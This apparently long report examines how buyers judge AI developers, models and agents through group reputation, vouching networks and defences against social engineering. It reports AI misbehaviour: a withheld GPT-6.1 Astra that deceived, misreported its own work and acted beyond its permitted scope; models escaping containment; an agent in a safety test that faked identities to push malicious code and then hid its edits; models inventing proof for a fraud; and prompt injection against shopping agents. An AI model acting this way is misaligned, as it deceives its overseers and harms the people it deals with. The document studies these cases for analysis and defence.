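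One company's conduct can also vary from one matter to another. In the summer of 2026, Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company also ran Ox Alpha without telling users who was processing their files. Neither a stereotype of Chinese developers as careless nor one of them as careful would have predicted both decisions. Tirole argues that explaining such group reputations by a population's intrinsic character is futile, and treats them as products of the group's history.

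A start-up founder's former employer chose to hire them and saw their work for years. Liu and colleagues give the belief that Google's programmers are more skilled than average as an example of a stereotype. Because people take their skills with them to a new company, this belief may help a buyer judge a start-up's competence. It is less useful for judging conduct, because the founder is no longer subject to the old employer's rules on customer data or its reviews before release, and it can no longer dismiss them for ignoring these. The founder's reason for leaving also matters, but their CV would not show it. An engineer who left because the company cut corners may run a more careful one, while an engineer who found it too cautious may run a less careful one.

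An association decides how much to demand of its members, so a buyer needs to know what joining costs. Membership separates careful developers from careless ones if it costs the careless ones more. Suppose, with invented figures, that membership brings in £100,000 of extra business a year. A careful developer spends £50,000 preparing for the association's annual inspection, but a careless one would have to spend £300,000 on repairs to pass, so only the careful developer gains by joining.

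A joining fee alone doesn't show which developers are trustworthy, since trustworthy and untrustworthy ones pay the same. It can work if the association also expels members that misbehave. If the fee is £100,000 and membership brings benefits of £40,000 a year, a developer that stays for five years gains £100,000 overall, while one that is expelled after two years loses £20,000. But an association that depends on fees for its income has a reason not to expel anyone.

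A code of conduct that anyone may sign for free, and that nobody enforces, hardly separates careful developers from careless ones. Both can sign equally easily, so the signatories' record will be close to the whole industry's. Signing may become informative if somebody checks whether signatories keep their promises and publishes the breaches, because a careless developer that signs then risks public exposure. Refusing to sign a free code might also be informative, although a developer may refuse because it takes the promises more seriously than others do.

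### Whether a laboratory's record covers its next model

A laboratory's models also form a group, and buyers often judge a new one by the others. The laboratory can withhold a model that does badly in its own tests, so its name ought to be better evidence of a new model's quality than its country is. But a new model may differ from its predecessor in the respect that a buyer cares about.

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model for long and complex tasks. OpenAI said in its safety overview that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. A buyer who expected the improvement to continue would have looked forward to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release in October.

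On 28 September OpenAI announced that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it used external tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved by giving up less often on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

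GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor would therefore have been a misleading guide to how it behaved. Making a model more persistent can also make it less inclined to stop and ask. A laboratory's past models should therefore have a low *k* in the earlier formula when a buyer estimates how its next model will behave, especially after a change in training. The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, also had a mixed record. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that it was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint.

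The decision is more useful as evidence about how OpenAI decides what to release. OpenAI found a problem before customers did and gave up a planned launch, presumably losing some sales. A laboratory that cared only about sales might have released the model and hoped nobody noticed. Buyers can therefore reasonably think somewhat better of OpenAI's next release, even though the decision is no evidence that the next model will behave well.

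However, this is only one decision, and OpenAI made it under unusual scrutiny. *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, from Israel National News, reports that two of the company's models had escaped containment in July and broken into Hugging Face, and that the company had since disclosed other incidents. Jain said OpenAI has an extremely high bar for models it ships to users, so outsiders may learn little from a record of good releases about the models a laboratory runs internally. They also can't count the faults its tests missed, or the models it would have withheld under a stricter standard.

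### Good newcomers who pay for others' conduct

A newcomer from a group with a poor record starts with a low estimate through no fault of its own. The usual reply is that the estimate should change as individual evidence arrives, and the formula does change it. How long this takes depends on *k*. If the group succeeds 60% of the time, the newcomer succeeds 95% of the time and buyers require an estimate of at least 80%, the number of trials it needs is

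*n* = *k* × (0.80 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.80)

The newcomer needs 7 trials when *k* is 5 and 67 when *k* is 50. If it hides its affiliation and starts from the ordinary 0.50, it needs only 4. A good company from a distrusted group therefore has an honest reason to launch a model anonymously. Politis mentions a similar motive, which is that a laboratory can test a model without its name and reputation affecting users' judgements.

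The reply also assumes that somebody will give the newcomer those trials. In Tirole's model, a customer can offer an agent either a valuable task, in which cheating does great harm, or a safer task that is worth less. Suppose the customer gains 10 from the valuable task if the agent is honest and loses 10 if it cheats, while the safer task brings in 4 if the agent is honest and 2 if it cheats. The valuable task is then the better choice only if the customer is at least two-thirds sure the agent is honest.

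Some agents in the model are always honest, some always cheat, and opportunists do whichever pays. Let these make up 40%, 20% and 40% of the community, and suppose that customers have found out half of those who cheat. If the opportunists are behaving well, an agent with no known offence is honest with probability

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 89%

and gets the valuable task. If the opportunists are cheating, the probability is

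0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 57%

and the same agent, with the same clean record, gets only the safer one. An opportunist then gains less from staying clean, which makes cheating more attractive and can prove the customers right.

Tirole shows that a group's bad reputation can outlast its original cause. In his example, cheating is unusually profitable for a single period, and the members who cheat spoil their records. They then have less reputation to protect, so they keep cheating. Customers can't tell new members from old ones, so they distrust both. If members leave slowly enough, the new ones also find honesty unrewarding, and the group remains corrupt after all the original cheaters have gone. One period of strict enforcement doesn't fix this, because customers need to see a longer run of good conduct before they trust unknown members again.

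Şensoy (2014) found a similar effect in a repeated game between two players who can each cooperate or cheat. One player's prejudice could give the other a reason to cheat, and bias on one side alone could determine whether they came to trust each other. A group's poor record can therefore be accurate and still result partly from how customers treat its members.

Customers can weaken this effect by giving unfamiliar members small jobs whose results they can check, and by setting *k* no higher than the differences between members justify. Better information about individual members also helps, because in Tirole's account the group's reputation stops mattering once outsiders can see each member's conduct.

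## Vouching by people and services

Someone who has worked with a newcomer may know things about it that can't be learned from its nationality or its founders' careers. Vouching passes this knowledge on. A buyer can judge a vouch by asking what exactly the voucher asserts, what the voucher knows, and what the voucher would lose if the assertion were wrong.

Suppose a law firm recommends an AI developer to the firm with the supplier contracts and calls the developer "reliable". If the law firm means that the developer's model summarised 500 leases accurately, it is vouching for competence. The recommendation then doesn't cover what the developer did with its copies of the leases, which the law firm may have no way of knowing. If the developer pays for referrals, the law firm may even profit from a bad recommendation.

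### Vouching for keys and e-mail

PGP, an encryption program from 1991, popularized the "web of trust". To send someone a secret message, a PGP user needs that person's public key and must be sure it isn't an impostor's. Users therefore sign each other's keys, ideally after meeting in person and checking an identity document. GnuPG, a free program that works with PGP's format, traditionally accepts a key by default if one fully trusted user or three partly trusted users have signed it.

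Someone who signs a key confirms only that it belongs to a particular person. hyc (2026), a Mastodon user, points out that a web of trust therefore doesn't show how good that person is. A swindler with a genuine passport can collect as many signatures as anyone else. The signer knows what the passport showed. A careless signer loses little except other users' confidence.

The web of trust had problems even as a check on identity. In *I'm having difficulty understanding*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN, madhatter (2019) recalls criticisms made by Werner Koch, GnuPG's main author. Koch thought the system was too hard to understand and didn't scale, and that its public signatures revealed who had met whom and when. He preferred "trust on first use", in which software accepts a new contact's key and warns the user if the key later changes. This doesn't require anyone to vouch for the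 key, but it can't detect an impostor who was there from the start.

Vouch by Reference, a 2009 e-mail standard (RFC 5518), lets a service vouch for an organisation that sends mail. The sender adds a line to each message with its domain name, the kind of message (such as a receipt or a newsletter) and the services that vouch for it. The recipient's mail server picks a service it already trusts and checks whether that service vouches for this kind of mail from this domain. A spammer gains nothing by inventing a service, because no recipient would trust it. The server also has to confirm by other means that the message came from the domain.

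The standard lets each service decide how much it needs to know about a sender, and sets no penalty for vouching for a bad one. A service that vouches for spammers may lose recipients' trust. But if senders pay its fees, it may be slow to drop a bad customer.

### Vouching for code contributors

Open-source projects let outsiders propose code changes in pull requests, which maintainers review. In *Vouch*, Mitchell Hashimoto (2026) argues that the effort of understanding a project used to keep out most poor contributions, and that AI tools have removed this barrier. His system, also called Vouch, lets trusted people vouch for contributors. Willison (2026) covered it on 7 February in a note also titled *Vouch*.

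A project that uses Vouch keeps a text file of account names, with a minus sign in front of those it has denounced. Collaborators with enough access can vouch for or denounce people by commenting on an issue (a bug report or request), and can include a reason. When someone opens an issue or pull request, a script looks up their account. Depending on the settings, it can close contributions from everyone without a vouch or only from people the project has denounced. It doesn't check bots or collaborators who can already change the code.

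Each project decides how people earn a vouch. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* quotes Hashimoto's own policy, under which newcomers only have to introduce themselves and describe what they want to contribute. Maintainers still review their code. Vouched newcomers can't vouch for others unless the project gives them that right.

Under this policy, a vouch means little more than that someone deserves a reviewer's time, and a maintainer may give one after reading only a short introduction. If the newcomer submits rubbish, the maintainer loses some time and can denounce them, but the software doesn't penalise the maintainer for the mistake.

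Projects can also read each other's lists, so a person vouched for by one is automatically welcome in another. Hashimoto hopes that projects with shared values will form a web of trust in which both vouches and denunciations spread. A later release lets an organisation keep one list for all its projects. However, a strict project that reads a lenient project's list will admit people it would otherwise have turned away.

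Vouching is more personal on Tangled, a code-hosting site, where a user who receives a pull request can vouch for or denounce its author, and others in the user's circle see the result. According to oppi.li's *2026-19* (2026), a Tangled developer's log, the site now attaches the pull request to the vouch as evidence. Someone who doesn't share the voucher's standards can read the code and judge it themselves.

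### Evidence of results

There is little evidence that either system works. Hashimoto describes Vouch as experimental. oppi.li's *2026-18* (2026), an earlier entry in the Tangled developer's log, reports that vouches are very useful for identifying trustworthy pull requests, but this is a developer's early impression of their own product. Vouch had more than 3,000 GitHub stars eleven days after Hashimoto created it, which shows interest but not use.

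The size of the problem that Vouch addresses gives some idea of what Vouch could achieve. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", meaning low-quality generated work, and found 1,786 in 76 projects. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, and was still 335 in July. These figures leave out any slop that maintainers rejected without marking it.

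The 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 accounts, most of which submitted only one. If every project had shared its denunciations and blocked each account immediately after its first offence, this would have prevented at most 712 of the pull requests, or 40%. The other 60% were first offences, which a project could have stopped only by keeping out unknown accounts. That would also have kept out honest first-time contributors until someone vouched for them.

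Only a few projects may find this worthwhile. Half of the affected projects had fewer than five marked pull requests, while two projects, one of them Hugging Face's Transformers library, accounted for 42% of the total. Projects have other options. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined the rules of 67 prominent open-source projects and communities. Some ban AI-generated contributions, some require contributors to disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for the result, and others apply their existing quality standards to everyone.

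A proper test of Vouch would compare similar projects with and without it and count both the good contributors who gave up and the bad contributions it kept out.

### Combining many vouches

In *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, rosslazer describes a program that collects Vouch lists from across GitHub and combines them into a score for each user, giving more weight to vouches from projects with many stars. A commenter objected that people could raise their own scores by creating projects that vouch for them, especially if they also bought stars. The commenter suggested something closer to PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, in which a link from an important page counts for more. rosslazer liked the idea but had chosen the simplest method because so few projects had adopted Vouch.

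In 2003, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed EigenTrust, which applies much the same idea to trust in file-sharing networks. Each member divides one unit of trust among the others according to how well they have served it. A member's score is the sum of the trust it receives, with each contribution weighted by the giver's score. Because every score depends on other scores, a computer starts with a guess and recalculates until the scores stop changing.

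A ring of false accounts can exploit this by trusting only each other, so that trust flows into the ring and never leaves. EigenTrust counters this by returning a share *a* of all trust to a few members known to be honest in every round. Let ε be the share of honest members' trust that goes to the ring. The ring's share of all trust, *x*, settles where

*x* = (1 − *a*) × [ε(1 − *x*) + *x*], so *x* = (1 − *a*)ε / [*a* + (1 − *a*)ε]

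If honest members give 1% of their trust to the ring and *a* is zero, the ring ends up with all the trust. If *a* is 15%, it ends up with about 5%. The number of false accounts doesn't change either result. The protection comes from the members chosen at the start, so a PageRank-style score that treats all projects alike could still be farmed.

Advogato, a website for free-software developers that Raph Levien launched in 1999, limited how much trust each member could pass on. Members certified each other, and the site calculated how much trust could flow from a few chosen members to everyone else. Each accepted account used up one unit of trust. If an attacker fooled three honest members who could each pass on at most 5 units, no more than 15 of the attacker's accounts would get in, however many the attacker created.

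This makes new accounts nearly useless to the attacker, but fooling more honest members still helps. An attacker who fools 30 of them can get 150 units. Honest people whom few members know may also be left out, because too little trust reaches them.

EigenKarma, a more recent proposal for online communities, doesn't need a common set of starting members. It treats each upvote as a sign of trust and calculates scores from each reader's viewpoint. A reader who has never upvoted anyone gets no help from it.

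### Payments between AI agents

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses the flow idea to limit how much money AI agents can lose to dishonest sellers. In this system, each link between two agents has a capacity measured in money. Suppose agent E wants to pay agent C 5 units for a job. E has never dealt with C, but trusts B, and B trusts C. The payment can go ahead if both links have at least 5 units of unused capacity.

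A program on a blockchain then transfers the money from E to C and reserves 5 units on each link, so no other payment can use them. If E reports that the job went well, the reserved units become available again and E gains a direct link to C with a capacity of 5. If E reports that it went badly, each link permanently loses 5 units. If E reports nothing before a deadline, the links return to their previous state.

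Agents in this system vouch for a seller by paying it and reporting that they were satisfied. If agent B vouches for seller C and C then cheats buyer E, E loses its money and B loses 5 units of E's trust.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the protection with an attacker whom honest agents trust through two links of 10 units each. The attacker can create any number of false identities that trust each other without limit, but honest agents never have more than 20 units at risk at once.

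A newcomer can buy its first link from an agent that the system treats as honest from the start. A non-refundable fee of 50 buys a link with a capacity of 50, so a newcomer that immediately steals 50 only recovers its fee. Newcomers can earn more capacity from satisfied customers, including newcomers that plan to cheat later.

Dishonest buyers can also cause harm by falsely giving negative reports, which use up the capacity of links between honest agents. AgentValve limits this by capping the number of links in a route. If the cap is *H*, dishonest buyers can destroy at most *H* − 1 units of that capacity for each unit they have paid to honest agents. With a cap of 6, payments of 100 units could destroy up to 500 units of capacity.

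Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links derived from about six months of Ethereum transactions. They treated five parts of the network as hostile and added up to 10,000 false identities. Under two simpler rules, one that counted positive reports and one that added up the value of the transactions behind them, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities. With AgentValve, the amount at risk never exceeded the capacity of the links into the hostile part. A correct proof would guarantee this result, so the test mainly confirms that the software follows the design.

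They also tested whether ordinary payments could get through. The table shows what happened to 100 attempted payments under three sets of limits.

| Links allowed per route | Routes allowed per payment | Accepted | Blocked by the limits | Impossible under any limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 13% | 43% | 44% |
| 6 | 4 | 41% | 15% | 44% |
| 10 | 8 | 50% | 6% | 44% |

Even with the loosest limits, half of the payments failed. Every pair of agents had a route between them, but the links often had too little capacity. In artificial networks of up to 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, almost all payments succeeded under loose limits. Zhang and colleagues expect acceptance to improve as the market grows, but a real market might grow without becoming as evenly connected as the artificial networks.

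AgentValve would matter most when two parties deal with each other for the first time. In the Ethereum data, 87% of transfers were between pairs that had dealt with each other before, and such pairs could often use a direct link in AgentValve. A payment over a single link would cost about $0.04 to $0.21 in fees, roughly three times as much as an ordinary transfer.

AgentValve limits the money at risk at any one time, but not total losses. If buyers don't notice that an attacker has cheated them until after the deadline, the links recover and the attacker can steal again. With a limit of 20 units, ten rounds would cost honest agents 200. The limit also covers only payments, so a firm that pays an agent £5 to read a supplier contract has £5 at risk by this measure, however much damage leaking the contract would do.

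### Whether trust is transitive

Shared lists and trust networks rely on trust being transitive to some degree, meaning that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A has a reason to trust C. The main argument for this is that B has evidence that A lacks. If B has good judgement and has seen C's work, A would lose useful information by ignoring B's opinion.

But A then has to trust B's judgement of other people, which is different from trusting B's work, since a brilliant programmer may be a poor judge of character. GnuPG allows for this by separating whether a key is genuine from how far the user trusts its owner to check other people's keys.

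Even good judges make mistakes, and these compound along a chain. Suppose that when a trustworthy member vouches for someone, that person is trustworthy 90% of the time, and that when an untrustworthy member does so, the figure is 20%. If the voucher is trustworthy with probability *p*, the probability for the next person is

0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.7*p*

If the buyer is certain about the first voucher, the probability is 90% after one vouch, 78% after three and 72% after five. It levels off at 67% in longer chains, where knowing the first voucher no longer helps. GnuPG limits the length of chains, which prevents people from relying on such weak evidence.

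Several people vouching for the same newcomer can make up for individual mistakes, but only if they judge independently. Suppose half of all newcomers are good, and each person vouches for 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. One vouch raises the probability that a newcomer is good from 50% to 75%, and three independent vouches raise it to 96%. If two of the three people are only repeating what the third told them, the probability stays at 75%. Flow-based metrics don't correct for this, because each of the three can pass on trust separately.

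Honest newcomers without contacts may get no vouch. Hashimoto's policy avoids this by making vouches easy to get, but an easy vouch is weaker evidence, particularly when a language model can write the introduction. Sellers without contacts can join AgentValve by paying its entry fee, but the fee excludes those who can't afford it.

Linked evidence helps when whoever is vouching has different standards from the buyer, and so does making the vouch more specific. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that agents collect signed credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents, instead of a single overall score. A buyer would still have to decide whether the issuer was good at judging legal translation.

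If projects share a list of distrusted people, one unjustified denunciation could shut someone out of all of them. TrustNet, which Cobleigh designed for online communities, passes trust along a chain of people but does not pass along explicit statements of distrust. If Carole says she distrusts Bob, this removes him only from her own set of trusted people. She can still choose to adopt blocks made by someone she trusts.

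A vouch can also become outdated. If an agent has a 2% chance each week of changing in some important way, it has only a 59% chance of going six months without such a change. An expiry date would prompt the voucher to check again, but renewing vouches takes time, and a busy voucher may renew without checking. Vouch's file format has no field for an expiry date, although a project's version history can show when someone added a name.

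Vouchers would probably be more careful if mistakes cost them something, for example a deposit. *Traxia (2026)*, a proposed system for scientific publishing by AI agents, lets agents stake their reputation on a piece of work. They lose reputation in proportion to the stake if the work is retracted, and gain reputation in proportion to it if others can reproduce the results well enough. Suppose that every piece of work meets one of these fates, and that *q* is the chance that it is reproduced. Vouching then pays if

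*q* > penalty / (penalty + bonus)

If the penalty is four times the bonus, an agent should vouch only for work that it thinks has more than an 80% chance of success. A larger stake raises the possible gain and loss in proportion, so the threshold stays the same. The penalty applies only if somebody discovers the error.

Higher penalties would make vouches more informative but also rarer. A voucher who could lose standing and gains nothing by helping a stranger will often refuse, so the newcomers who most need a vouch would find it hardest to get one.

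### Vouching for AI developers and models

None of these systems was built to vouch for an AI developer or a model. Vouch and Tangled deal with people who contribute code. AgentValve covers AI agents that sell services, but Zhang and colleagues ran it only as a prototype on a local test network.

The ERC-8004 registry lets users leave feedback on agents. *Web3 x AI Agents (2025)* counts 21,872 addresses that have done so, only 7% of the number that have registered agents. It recommends making feedback harder to fake, for example by requiring proof that each reviewer is a distinct person.

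A useful vouch for a model would need to say more than a name on a list does. It could identify the exact version, the task, the period of use, the error rate and any payment from the developer. For example, a company might state that one version read 2,000 of its contracts between March and June and made mistakes in 40. Another buyer could then compare those contracts with its own, and ignore the statement once the version changed. Certifiers sell statements like this, based on a published standard.

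Even a detailed vouch from another user of Crouton Alpha would cover only the model's competence. OpenRouter is better placed to vouch for the provider's conduct, because it has a contract with the provider and presumably knows who it is. But OpenRouter's listing includes few promises about data, and OpenRouter may not be able to see what happens on the provider's computers and would lose nothing if a leak stayed secret.

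## Impersonation and other social engineering

People who vouch for a newcomer can be mistaken, sometimes because the newcomer deliberately misled them. Social engineering means getting a person, or a model acting on a person's behalf, to grant trust that the evidence does not support. The deceiver may use someone else's reputation, fake one, or earn one in order to abuse it.

An impostor poses as somebody who already has a good reputation, for example by taking over an abandoned model name on Hugging Face. Other attackers invent a record, perhaps with a Sybil attack or a made-up award. Others do honest work until people trust them with something worth stealing or sabotaging. Checking the account's identity can expose an impostor, and checking the raters or the award can expose a fake record. Neither check exposes an attacker who earned trust through honest work, because the name and the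 record are both real.

### The copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as a tool for finding and removing personal information in text. Soon afterwards a Hugging Face account called Open-OSS offered what looked like the same model. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, reports that Open-OSS had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and kept the link to OpenAI's real documentation. But its files included a program that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers.

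The copy reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 recorded downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer found the harmful program on 7 May and reported it to Hugging Face, which removed the repository.

Open-OSS relied on OpenAI's reputation, but its own popularity was probably fake. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made from a first name, a last name and a number, and another 153 combined an adjective, a noun and a number. HiddenLayer considers these 657 names auto-generated and suspects that the accounts weren't genuine. A few may belong to real people, who choose such names too, but that would hardly explain why only ten accounts had any other kind of name. Some of the suspected accounts also followed a second publisher, which had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical harmful program two weeks earlier.

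HiddenLayer considers the figure of 244,000 downloads almost certainly inflated. It works out at nearly four downloads a second for 18 hours, and a script can download the same files repeatedly. Downloading the files did no harm by itself, because users had to start the program by hand. The attack also worked only on Windows. HiddenLayer doesn't estimate how many people ran the program.

Even so, the false numbers could have attracted real victims. A user who saw the repository at the top of the list might have assumed that thousands of others had already tried it safely.

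A user could have caught the impostor by starting from OpenAI's own website and following its link to the real model. This check takes a minute or two. If it costs a firm £1 of an employee's time, and stolen passwords would cost the firm £50,000, the check is worthwhile as long as more than one repository in 50,000 is an impostor. Employees may forget to do it, so a firm could instead allow downloads only from approved accounts, but this would shut out small developers until somebody has time to approve them. Starting from the developer's website also doesn't work for a genuine newcomer, which has no well-known website.

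### How an attacker earned control of xz-utils

Xz-utils is a free set of file-compression tools found in most Linux systems. In 2021 a volunteer, Lasse Collin, was maintaining it largely by himself. That autumn a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful improvements.

In the spring of 2022, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to bring in another maintainer. Collin answered that xz-utils was an unpaid hobby, that his health limited what he could do, and that Tan might take on a bigger role. The complaining accounts left almost no other trace. Many people who have studied the case suspect that whoever controlled Tan's account also ran them, but nobody has proved it.

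Collin gradually gave Tan more responsibility, and by March 2023 Tan was publishing the project's releases. In February 2024 Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor that could have let its owner take control of affected computers over the internet. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, revealed it on 29 March after investigating why remote logins on a test system were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then the backdoor had reached test and early-release versions of several Linux systems, but hardly any of the stable versions that most servers run. Nobody has publicly established who Tan was.

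A reputation score would have made Tan look safest just before the attack. Under the beta formula, a contributor with 500 good contributions and no bad ones scores 0.998. Tan's work was good evidence of competence but very weak evidence of what Tan would do with the power to publish releases, because an honest helper and a patient attacker would both have sent useful improvements for two years. If one volunteer in a thousand is a patient attacker, the share is no smaller among volunteers with two years of perfect conduct. The Vouch tool wouldn't have helped, because Collin would gladly have vouched for Tan.

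A stricter release process might have caught the backdoor. The packages Tan published contained a file missing from the project's public source code. Someone who built the package from the public code and compared the two could have found it. However, harmless differences of this kind were common, so a reviewer would have had to look into each one.

This check mainly requires skilled labour. If it takes an hour a week for each project, a company that relies on 1,000 open-source projects would need about 50,000 hours a year, or roughly 30 full-time employees. Companies could share the work, since they rely on many of the same projects. Collin had nobody to share it with, which is partly why he welcomed Tan's help.

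### Reputation inflation in AI supply chains

AI developers also build on components from strangers, including models, datasets and the tool servers that agents connect to. *AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation*, an entry in the catalogue of attack methods kept by the American non-profit MITRE, describes attackers who make such components look trustworthy before exploiting that trust. These attackers publish from established accounts with a history of legitimate projects. They collect real downloads and stars and get other projects to depend on their work, often by releasing harmless versions first.

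MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* describes a harmful update to something people have already adopted. Buyers tend to examine a component most carefully when they first consider using it, so an update may get less attention. Xz-utils follows this pattern closely, although it isn't an AI component. The Open-OSS copy fits less well because most of its likes were probably fake.

A rug pull could be harder to find in a model than in ordinary software. Freund traced the slow logins to particular code, but nobody can read a model's billions of parameters the way they read code. An update could add a hidden trigger like those in the experiments that Hu and colleagues cite.

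A firm can protect itself by treating each update as a new component and testing it before use. If a firm uses 20 outside components, each updated monthly, and each update takes a day to test, the testing would take 240 working days a year, or about one full-time employee's work. The firm would also run old versions for longer, including any with security holes that the updates fix. Ordinary tests could still miss a hidden trigger.

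### An AI agent that invented supporters

Tan's approach took somebody more than two years of work. AI agents could make that kind of effort much easier, and one has already tried to pressure a maintainer with false identities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes what happened while the institute was testing how well seven models could solve cybersecurity challenges. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

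In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name, a form of whitewashing. The maintainer rejected the code.

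As in the xz-utils case, a small project's maintainer faced pressure from people who may not have existed. But Tan had a record of useful work by the time the backdoor appeared, whereas the agent had only fake supporters and spent at most four days on the attempt.

The same agent also tried to get malicious code to other people, or to the AI coding tools they used. Another agent left a public message offering to work with others on the challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these accounts, so anyone judging one of them by its history would have been judging several agents at once.

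AISI urges caution in interpreting these events. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible unless the agent went beyond its limits. AISI doesn't know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and found no evidence that anyone was harmed. The incident shows that a model can use these tactics without being told to, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

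The check that worked was careful human review, in which the maintainer judged the code itself and ignored how many accounts supported it. Such review takes time, which many projects are already short of because of low-quality AI-generated contributions. AISI noted that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being alert. AISI could have stopped the agent sooner by monitoring the test live, and it is now building such monitoring. It is also restricting internet access, which could make the tests less realistic if taken too far.

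### Model-run sellers

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) tested whether models would run a common online fraud if asked. The seller offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance, but never delivers anything. Squire, who works for the security company F-Secure, gave ten models instructions that never called this a scam. Each model played both the seller and the buyer in 120 conversations, which covered four types of buyer.

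The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, or 61%. Running all the conversations cost at most $18. If every paying buyer had sent $35, the lower of the two advance payments in the seller's instructions, the fraud would have brought in about $25,800. Real people might be harder to fool than these buyers, who were instructed to want the furniture. But even if only one real buyer in a hundred paid, the payments would far exceed the cost of the conversations.

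Models differed greatly as sellers. xAI's Grok refused the role every time. Anthropic's Opus accepted it in 113 conversations, but in 88 of them it agreed that the buyer didn't have to pay anything until delivery. Moonshot's Kimi played the seller in 107 conversations and got paid in 99 of them.

Three of the buyer types paid in about nine out of ten conversations in which the seller took part. One of these, a cautious buyer, disliked paying in advance but usually gave in when the seller offered to take half now and half on delivery. The fourth type wanted proof that the seller was a person who could be found again, such as a full name, a phone number or a profile with a history, and paid in only 21% of conversations. Some sellers overcame this by inventing the proof. Kimi made up a phone number in 16 of these conversations and was paid in all 16.

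The buyer could have exposed the false phone numbers by calling them, but the experiment didn't allow calls. Asking for a number without calling it verifies very little. Paying on delivery would have protected the buyer without any proof of identity, though an honest seller would have made a wasted trip if the buyer changed their mind.

Sellers may also lie less when lying reduces their sales. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reports that model-run merchants readily invented product features when lying carried no penalty, but did this much less often once they lost sales by lying. A marketplace would therefore have to detect enough lies to make lying unprofitable.

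### False credentials in Magentic Marketplace

A person who lets a model do the shopping relies on it to see through such claims. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Microsoft, built a simulated market to study this and other problems. Model-run agents act for both the customers and the businesses, which are Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

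A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with their agents, receives offers and pays for one. The customer's gain is

gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. If the items usually cost $11, a suitable meal for $10 leaves the customer $12 better off, while a $10 meal at a restaurant without the live music they asked for leaves them $10 worse off.

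To test manipulation, the researchers changed how businesses described themselves. Some descriptions claimed false credentials, such as an entry in the Michelin restaurant guide. Others contained invented reviews and claims of popularity, or warned about food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Two more used prompt injection, planting text that looks like an instruction to the customer's agent. They then compared how many payments businesses received with these descriptions and with an honest one.

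| Model buying for the customer | Effect of false credentials and reviews | Effect of planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | Little | Little |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little | More payments in the restaurant market with the stronger version |
| GPT-4o | Some increase in payments | Often received every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Clear increase in payments | Often received every payment |
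| Qwen3-4B | Clear increase in payments | Often received every payment |
| Qwen3-14B | Too few purchases to judge | Too few purchases to judge |

The newer or larger commercial models mostly resisted manipulation. It is unclear whether GPT-4.1 was more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash, because a figure caption on Microsoft's summary page, *Magentic Marketplace*, says it was significantly more vulnerable, which conflicts with the paper's account.

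The experiment also can't show whether the resistant models recognised the credentials as false. No business in the test had a true credential, and the agents had no way to look one up. A model that ignored all credentials would therefore do as well as one that could tell true from false. In a real market, a model that ignored all credentials would also ignore an honest newcomer's certificate, which may be the only evidence the newcomer has.

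A dishonest business might not need false credentials if it answers quickly, because an agent that accepts the first offer leaves itself no time to check who made it. When several businesses made offers, agents picked the first one they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market.

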